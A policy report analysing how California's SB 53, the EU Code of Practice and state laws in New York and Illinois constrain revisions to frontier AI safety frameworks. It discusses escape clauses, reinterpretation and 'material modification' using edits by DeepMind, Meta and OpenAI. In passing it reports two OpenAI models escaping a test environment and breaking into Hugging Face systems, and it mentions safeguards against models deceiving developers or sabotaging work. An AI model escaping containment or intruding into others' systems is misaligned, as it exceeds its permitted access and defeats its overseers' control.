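# How Mandatory Transparency Laws Constrain Revisions to Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

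## Safety frameworks and the laws that now cover them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, often called frontier models. Severe risks are those that could kill many people or do enormous damage, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or conducting a cyberattack without human direction. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and all three have since revised theirs.

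Companies use different terms, but their safety frameworks have much the same parts. Capability thresholds describe what a model would have to be able to do before the developer treats it as dangerous. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold, and safeguards are the protections the developer will put in place if it has. Governance provisions specify who makes decisions under the framework and who checks them.

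Suppose a developer worries that its next model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Its framework might set the threshold at the model giving a novice much more help than a search engine would. The developer commits to test for this before each release, perhaps by comparing how far novices get on a planning task with and without the model. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must block requests of that kind and protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) before anyone outside the company can use it. The chief executive makes the final decision on the advice of a safety committee and informs the board.

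Each of those statements is a commitment whose strength depends on its wording. A developer that says it "will" test every model commits to more than one that says it "may" test models "where appropriate". Changing a single verb can therefore weaken a framework considerably.

Until 2025, no law required AI developers to have a safety framework or to follow it. General rules against misleading the public applied, as they do to any company's claims about itself, but a developer could change a threshold or drop a test at any time without explaining why. Laws in California and the European Union changed this.

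### California's SB 53

California's law grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, adopt safety protocols before training began, and undergo annual independent audits. Newsom asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence, and a state working group on frontier models followed. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" but did not endorse any particular bill.

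*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how to implement the law, explains what its title means in practice. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check their claims. Legislators know too little to write detailed rules now, but may regret waiting until they know more. The hope is that this approach will produce evidence for better policy later.

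Newsom signed the resulting statute, State Senator Scott Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a much narrower law than its predecessor, without the shutdown requirement, pre-training duties or audits. The legislature also loosened the bill before passing it. In the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an early draft required a safety protocol that "describes in specific detail" the developer's testing procedures. The enacted version requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, which leaves the developer considerable room to decide how much to promise. Legislators also removed the early draft's requirement for audits starting in 2030.

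Coverage depends on training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but only large ones must publish a framework. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions as the technology changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

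The framework must address catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to a billion dollars of damage. The routes to such harm covered by the statute include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum lists governance, mitigation, cybersecurity and the use of outside standards among the required contents. Developers must also cover risks from models they use only internally. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the published text.

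SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was enforceable by the Attorney General from that day. The state's best-known action against a developer so far is based on other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by agents the company was testing, lists unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its caption.

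Newsom now wants to go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the governor proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and an emergency power to shut AI down. Several of these ideas were in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. All of these measures are still proposals, and for now California law leaves the substance of a framework largely to the company that writes it.

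### The EU Code

The European regime is based on a binding statute, the AI Act. Article 55 puts duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes such risk when a model's training has used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act adds no revenue test. The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts drew up a code of practice to fill in the detail. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

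The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which this report calls the EU Code, applies only to the few companies with models in the systemic-risk class. It prescribes a framework's contents in more detail than SB 53 does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has yet reached, and must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must say what events trigger an evaluation, allow a safety margin in case its tests have missed something, and set out how it will update the framework.

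The two regimes also differ in who can read the framework. In California, companies publish their frameworks on their websites and may redact parts of them. Under the European regime, companies submit unredacted frameworks to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. The public is entitled at most to a summary, and only where publication is needed to reduce risk.

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the AI Act and bind every provider of a covered model, whether or not it has signed. Companies can choose how to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to do so, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes. A company that doesn't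 sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that signed the code and then ignored it would therefore lose its main evidence of compliance with a binding law.

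The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to models and order recalls. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The better-known ones are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. Most of these 12 are unlikely to have a model large enough for the safety chapter to matter to them.

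xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the safety chapter alone. It dismissed the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed, and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta refused outright. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures going well beyond the AI Act, in a statement that Euronews (2025) carried. Chinese developers were missing from the first list, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the later one. SB 53 leaves no comparable choice, since a developer above its thresholds is covered whether it approves of the law or not.

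### New York and Illinois

Two more states have followed California with laws that closely resemble its own. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three laws together, as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The New York legislature's version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) covered developers based on their spending on computing power. It also banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a ban that California's SB 53 does not contain. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two statutes are now largely identical in scope.

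Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement California had twice dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state has required this.

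The table compares the four regimes. The starting dates for the American laws come from the accountancy firm KPMG and the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Regime | Who needs a framework | Signed or published | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (under the AI Act) | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10^25 operations | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
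| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars in annual revenue | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Closely modelled on California | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

More states may pass such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. Because the statutes are so similar, a large developer has good reason to write one framework for all the states. Any revision to that framework would then be subject to several laws at once.

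### The federal position

The United States has no federal statute on safety frameworks, and for most of the past year the federal government has tried to stop the states from legislating on AI. After a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which threatens to cut federal funds to states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

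Only Congress could cleanly displace those laws, and members have circulated drafts that would do so. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft "Great American AI Act". *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as an attempt to set a federal framework and suspend state rules while that framework becomes established. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and SB 53 appears to be such a law. Large developers would still have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so the draft would probably change who enforces that duty rather than end it.

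A Senate draft that surfaced in September would also override state laws. In exchange, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft has become law, so SB 53 still stands. The Congress elected in November is more willing to regulate, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill would have to get past a president who prefers light regulation and can veto it.

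On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The accord is voluntary, though described as "morally binding" in the CBS News report *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Its legal status is roughly that of safety frameworks before 2025.

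SB 53 and the EU Code give frameworks a firmer legal basis, but the developer still writes the framework, decides how much to promise in it, and may revise it later. This report examines what happens to frameworks when the law requires developers to follow them and explain any changes.

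## When a published promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 turns a developer's own promises into legal duties. A company that commits to testing every model for help with biological weapons must run the test, but a competitor that never made the commitment has no such duty under SB 53, even if its model is more dangerous.

A law can require a safety framework to cover certain topics, require a certain level of safety, or require the developer to follow its own framework. California and Europe combine these requirements differently, and the combination determines what a developer can achieve by revising the framework.

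### What SB 53 demands

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, whose main provision requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The penalty section makes it a violation for a developer to break "its own frontier AI framework". The Attorney General does not have to show that the breach hurt anyone or that the law required the commitment. For example, if a developer adds a promise to its framework to consult outside biologists, it has to keep that promise. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, described this as making companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

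The framework must address ten topics: governance, mitigation, cybersecurity, outside standards, internal use, and how the developer sets capability thresholds, reviews its safeguards before deployment, uses third parties to assess risk, responds to critical incidents and updates the framework.

The developer only has to describe its approach to each topic, so even a weak approach meets the requirement. A company could cover third-party assessment by truthfully writing that it rarely asks third parties to assess its models. SB 53 does set some minimum, because it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a page of good intentions would probably fail that definition. But it never specifies how low the risk must be before a developer may release a model. The legislature's findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion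 to foreseeable risks, but legislative findings do not create legal duties.

SB 53 therefore requires developers to cover certain topics in their safety frameworks and to act consistently with what they publish, but it does not set a level of safety they must meet. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum requirement as adopting a plan of your choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, even the audits that legislators dropped from the bill would have assessed whether developers complied "with their own safety protocols".

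A ban on false statements backs up the duty to comply. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

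That exception covers only statements. Suppose a company misreads its own framework, skips a safeguard and announces that it has complied. If the mistake was reasonable, the company has a defence for the announcement but no equivalent defence for skipping the safeguard.

The ban on false statements also covers blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies outside the filed framework, but it is less useful against broken promises. A company that made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind did not make a false statement, though one that never meant to keep its promise probably did.

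### How a framework becomes binding in Europe

In Europe, a framework's legal force is less direct. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The requirement to have a safety framework comes from the code rather than Article 55, which does not mention frameworks. Providers may rely on the code until a formal European standard replaces it.

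The EU Code, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date. At least once a year, a signatory must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses and the reasons for them. If it expects further lapses, it must draw up a plan to prevent them.

In California, breaking a published commitment is therefore a violation in itself. In Europe, it shows that the company has not implemented its framework and so has not followed the code. The company then loses its chosen proof that it meets Article 55, though it could still argue that it had dealt with the risk in some other way.

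Europe does demand a level of safety, though not a numerical one. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are "acceptable". Each company chooses its own criteria, but must justify them and explain how they keep the risk acceptable. The framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the code's glossary places beyond best practice. The Georgetown research centre CSET regards the chapter as a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond what the industry was doing. That seems right about the process, but the standard for the outcome is much looser, since two companies could reasonably disagree about what counts as acceptable.

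A provider that did not sign the code, such as Meta, could satisfy the European Commission without any document resembling a framework if it can show that it has assessed and mitigated the risks. The AI Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union (European Union, 2024), but the Commission still describes this one as voluntary.

| | Topics | Level of safety | Consistency with the developer's own words |
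|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ten, each described as an approach | None | Required directly; any breach is a violation |
| EU Code | A detailed list of contents | Risk must be "acceptable" by criteria the provider sets and justifies | Required as part of following the code |
| AI Act, for providers outside the code | No framework required | Providers must mitigate systemic risks and secure their models adequately | No separate duty |

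### Deploying without the promised safeguard

Suppose a developer's framework rules out deploying any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, unless a filter blocks such requests. Tests show that the developer's new model could do this. The filter won't be ready for months, but the company wants to launch next week.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its longest-standing safety framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". According to Fortune (2026), the framework commits OpenAI not to release a model rated "High" until it has put safeguards in place.

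The company could launch without the filter. In California that would violate SB 53, even if nobody misused the model. On or before the day of deployment, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. An accurate report would reveal that the filter was missing, and implying that it worked would be a second violation. In Europe the company would have to record the lapse in its next review of the framework. If its criteria for acceptable risk depended on the filter, it would also have broken the rule against proceeding.

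Alternatively, the company could amend the framework before launching, replacing the sentence about the filter with a commitment to monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. SB 53 permits this. The company must still describe its approach to mitigation, but the approach can be weaker than before, and no official has to approve it. The company must, however, follow its own amendment procedure, because updating the framework is one of the ten topics the framework must address, and the duty to comply covers that part too. If the framework allows only the board to make changes, a chief executive who deletes the sentence without the board has violated the framework.

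Amending the framework first achieves less in Europe. The new text must still be state of the art, and the company must explain to the AI Office, in a report on the model, why the risk is acceptable without the filter. The report must state the safety margin the company allowed and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can find that reasoning inadequate even if the company followed its amended framework. In California, the Attorney General would have no comparable ground for objecting.

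The company's last option is to use an escape clause, if its framework has contained one from the start. Such a clause might allow deployment without the filter if "other measures reduce the risk to a similar degree", or if a competitor has already released an equally capable model. Using the clause complies with the framework, so under SB 53 the company has neither breached nor modified it, and does not have to publish a new version or justify a change. The transparency report may show which measures the company used, but SB 53 does not require the company to explain why it invoked the clause.

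This means that invoking an escape clause attracts less legal scrutiny than amending the framework to the same effect. How well the clause protects the company depends on its terms. If it applies only when a competitor has released a model with certain capabilities, outsiders can check whether that has happened, and a company that invoked the clause wrongly would be in breach. A breach is much harder to prove if the clause allows other measures that reduce the risk "to a similar degree". In Europe, neither kind of clause would be sufficient by itself, because a competitor's release does not make the company's own model acceptably safe.

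### Whether the explanation can come after the launch

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after making a material modification to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. The company in the example might therefore approve its amendment on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later. The statute does not define "material".

The statute does not expressly forbid a developer from launching a model under a revised framework before publishing the revision, and its wording fits better with allowing this. It describes a developer that "makes" a modification and then has 30 days to publish it, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the rule in the same order. If a change took effect only on publication, the 30 days would have little purpose. There is a respectable argument, however, that the old framework binds until the new one is published, because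 the framework a developer must comply with is also the one it must publish. The act's instruction to courts to construe it liberally, in line with its purposes, supports that argument. A cautious company would avoid the question by publishing before it launched.

Even on the first reading, the company could hardly keep the change secret. Its transparency report is due by Tuesday, when the old framework is still on its website. If the report suggested that the company had met its framework without mentioning the new version, it could mislead readers. So the company can launch before it justifies the change, but probably not before it gives some public sign that the framework has changed.

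This protection does not apply when a developer uses a model only internally. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a transparency report. A company could drop a safeguard for its own researchers' use of a model and act on the change for up to 30 days before publishing anything. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

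The European deadlines are tighter. Every framework update must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office must have access to the update within five business days of the company's final approval. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to submit it, but only if the company explains its reasons for proceeding in an interim report. By launch day, the regulator would therefore normally know why the company considers the model safe. It would also learn the reasons for a framework change within about a week of the company approving it. The public is entitled to a summary at most, so it might not learn either.

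### Reinterpreting the text

The first public dispute over SB 53's duty to comply concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It involved none of the three routes in the example. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work, when the company uses a "High" model internally.

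OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it had "recently realized" that this part of its framework was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to be necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It planned to clarify this part in future versions of the framework.

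The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear and objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

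If the broader reading was right and the safeguards applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them. It acknowledged in the same system card that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal deployment. Under OpenAI's own narrower reading, compliance depended on a capability for which it had no robust tests, only proxies such as a benchmark of computer tasks.

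SB 53 contains no rule for choosing between what a developer meant and what a reader would naturally understand. If OpenAI's note merely explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had not modified the framework and did not have to justify a change. If the note narrowed the commitment, it was an amendment in substance, and OpenAI should arguably have published a revised framework within 30 days. A developer that can choose between these descriptions can call a change an explanation, which is easier than amending the framework. The best evidence against a convenient reading would be internal documents showing that staff understood the text differently before the launch.

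### "Aim to" and "as appropriate"

The disputed sentence was at least meant to be mandatory. Much of the wording in safety frameworks is softer, so the duty to comply requires less. A developer that says it "will" test every model breaks its framework the first time it skips a test. If it says only that it "aims to" test every model, one skipped test is weak evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company made no real attempt. A developer that says it "may" test its models cannot break that commitment by skipping tests.

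The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the developer, so to prove a breach, the Attorney General would probably need evidence that nobody made the decision or that no reasonable person could have made it that way. Even with soft wording, a company that announces an aim it has no plan to pursue may have made a misleading statement about how it manages risk, and it could not claim good faith.

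OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and designated as its framework under SB 53, contains both statements that an investigator could check and statements that depend on OpenAI's judgment. OpenAI states that models covered by the document undergo a suite of evaluations before deployment, and that it documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. An investigator could check either statement by asking for the records. But whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI tailors its safeguards "as appropriate" to bring risk down to "acceptable levels". If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", though OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

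The EU Code also uses the word "appropriate" repeatedly, but defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That definition applies to the code's own text, not to the company's framework. Still, a signatory gains little by promising only the safeguards it considers appropriate, because the code separately requires safeguards that meet its definition.

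A firmly worded promise can also fail if its condition is vague. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts argued this met the definition of Critical. But one part of the definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the flaws in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models had reached the threshold.

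The incident also shows why it matters which document contains a commitment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the highest cyber tier in nearly the same way, but its section on safeguards provides for a limit on deployment and contains no explicit promise to halt development. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it adopts under the statute. For a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, the Attorney General would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements and show that OpenAI had misrepresented how it manages catastrophic risk.

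## Which changes have to be disclosed

A developer that amends its framework, rather than breaking or reinterpreting it, may have to disclose the change. The table compares the duties in SB 53's revision rules (section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code) with those in the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the EU Code.

| | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, counted from the day the company puts its model on the market |
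| Events that force an earlier review | Only those the developer names in its own framework | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it |
| Change that triggers disclosure | A material modification | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company's final approval |
| What the developer must produce | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework, a changelog of how and why it changed, a version number and a date |
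| Who sees it | Anyone, on the developer's website | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only if that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| What the developer may withhold | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Nothing from the AI Office; from the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

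Both regimes require a review about once a year, but only the EU Code lists events that require an earlier one. A signatory must reassess its framework if, for example, a serious incident suggests that its models' risks are no longer acceptable, even when the incident involved another company's similar model. SB 53 requires a developer to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but a developer with no criteria can wait for the annual review.

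Under the statute, the 30-day period starts only when the developer itself modifies its framework. A company that learns in February that one of its thresholds is useless can leave it unchanged until a review in December without missing a deadline. A summary in the National Law Review says that developers must update the framework "within 30 days of any material change", which could wrongly suggest that outside events also start the 30-day period.

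A developer must follow any criteria it writes down, just as it must follow the rest of its framework. The evaluation nonprofit METR offers developers a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes a promise of updates when material changes could undermine the framework's adequacy. This promise began as a European rule, but if a company copied it into its filed framework, California's Attorney General could enforce it.

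Companies can also lower their commitments to the legal minimum. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months", explaining in its changelog that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations".

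### What stays out of public view

SB 53's redaction rules apply to every document a developer publishes under the section, so a developer can redact parts of its justification for a change as well as parts of the framework. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

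Suppose a developer raises the test score at which it considers a model's hacking ability dangerous, and redacts both the old and new scores on security grounds. Readers might learn that the threshold had changed but not that it had become more permissive. An investigator could find out from the retained unredacted copies.

The EU Code requires companies to publish a summary only where necessary. It does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. The code sets no deadline for the summary, does not clearly require it to include the changelog, and does not require the company to mark what it has left out.

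A company is exempt from publishing a framework summary if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with reference models, which either were on the market before the code appeared or have already been through a full risk assessment. A company that keeps releasing more capable models could probably not rely on this exemption for long.

The public's right to an explanation from the largest developers comes mainly from California's SB 53. A signatory too small to be covered by it could rewrite its framework, send the AI Office a full changelog and lawfully publish nothing, if it could defend the view that a public summary was unnecessary.

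### What "material" could mean

A change too minor to be material should still appear on a Californian developer's website, because the developer must publish the framework it follows. But SB 53 does not require the developer to explain the change, mark the new wording or keep the old version online. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, so readers could see the changelog but not check it against the old texts.

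SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", and neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have issued guidance on the term. Mayer Brown, other law firms and a California State Assembly committee analysis from the week the bill passed all use the term without defining it. The act doesn't assign any agency to define it either. The Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but only for which models and developers the act covers. A court will probably have to define the term in an enforcement case, and until then each developer decides for itself which changes are material.

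On the narrowest reading, only a change to the framework as a whole counts as a modification, such as a new system of risk tiers. Zhu reads the statute this way, and the text refers to a modification "to its frontier AI framework" rather than to a commitment within it. The committee analysis also calls the bill "very light-touch", which doesn't fit a duty to justify every altered sentence. But people say they have modified a contract when they have changed one clause. The narrow reading would also let a developer delete its most important safeguard without giving a reason, provided it left the rest of the document unchanged.

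A much broader reading covers any change to what a single commitment requires. The best argument for it is based on the duty to comply. If breaking one commitment violates SB 53, then rewriting one commitment changes the developer's legal obligations. Zhu's coding rules show how this reading could work. Under them, a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, how much the developer discloses, or what happens after a given result. Rewording of equal force, corrected cross-references and new illustrative examples don't count, so the word "material" would still exclude some changes.

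The statute's wording gives this reading some further support. In AGORA's copy of the act, the rule for adding up training compute covers "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to a model. Fine-tuning can be a small adjustment, so "material" may be a fairly low bar. The act also uses a different word, "substantially", for the model changes that require a new transparency report, and courts tend to assume that legislators choose different words for a reason. Neither point is strong, because both passages concern models rather than documents.

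The broad reading would make disclosures long. Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Many readers would not finish a document that gave a separate reason for each one.

A third possible test is whether the change would matter to a regulator or the public. The legislature's findings state that reporting should give both groups "timely and accurate information". The act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements, and "materially" there most naturally means in a way that matters to the people relying on the statement. Securities law has a similar test. The weakness is that the developer has to judge what outsiders would care about, and it has an interest in underestimating it.

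This last reading is probably the best of the three, though it is the hardest to apply in advance. It fits the wording, because changing one commitment does modify the framework. It also serves the law's purpose by exempting changes that would not matter to an informed reader.

### Three real edits

Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each edited their safety frameworks before SB 53 became law, so none of these edits could have violated the act. If a developer made any of the same edits to a filed framework today, what it would have to disclose would depend heavily on how the act is read.

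DeepMind made its edit in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The EU Code already existed, but the Commission could not yet enforce the duties behind it. The edit changed the threshold at which DeepMind regards a model's contribution to AI research and development as dangerous. The threshold had required AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

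Zhu classed DeepMind's removal of "e.g. 2x" as a weakening because it took away the threshold's numerical anchor, even though Zhu's own coding rules exempt illustrative examples. That classification seems right, although DeepMind could argue that dropping an example changes no rule. Without the number, an outsider has little basis for arguing that the company has crossed the threshold.

Another change to the same sentence may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model capable of speeding up AI development no longer reaches the threshold until someone uses it for that purpose. The edit is plainly material on the single-commitment reading, and a regulator would probably want to know about it too.

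On the narrow reading, the edit would not count as material by itself, but Zhu found 32 material changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0, enough to make the whole revision material on any reading. DeepMind would therefore have to publish the new version with a justification. The dispute would be over whether the justification had to mention this threshold. SB 53 requires a justification "for that modification". If the modification is the new version, a general explanation might be enough, but if each altered commitment is a modification, each needs a reason.

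Meta's edit raises the more basic question of whether a company has to announce changes at all. In March 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework file with a revised one that was still labeled version 1.1. Most of the changes were trivial, such as American spellings, but Meta also deleted a few words that determined which models the framework covered. The framework had applied to models that matched or exceeded the capabilities of the existing frontier, and after the edit it applied only to models that exceeded them. Under the new wording, a company catching up with its rivals could release a model as capable as theirs without applying its framework.

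This edit changed only a few words, but it would be material on all three readings because the scope statement determines when every other commitment applies. Under SB 53, a developer that made the same change to a filed framework now would have to publish a justification within 30 days, but it could still reuse the version label. The EU Code would prevent that by requiring a version number and date for every update, but Meta has not signed it.

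OpenAI's edit is the hardest to classify. In April 2025, before either regime existed, the company published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework with a new footnote about models derived from other models. Such models can be made by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), fine-tuning, or quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power). Under the footnote, if the original model is below OpenAI's "High" threshold, models derived from it in these ways will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

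OpenAI could reasonably call this a clarification, since a compressed copy of a safe model is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original and the word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. But fine-tuning can add abilities, so a model just short of the threshold for biological weapons might cross it after further training on virology. The footnote is also relevant to SB 53's requirement that a framework explain how the developer decides when it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. The audience test favors disclosure, because an informed regulator would probably want to know about a default exemption for derived models. The single-commitment reading clearly favors it too, but under the narrow reading a footnote would almost never need to be disclosed.

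### Small edits that add up

The Meta file also contained an edit that Zhu judged immaterial. Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in a definition, which turned a closed list into an open one. One such edit has little effect, but twenty over a year could leave a framework with few fixed terms, even if no single edit seemed to need explaining.

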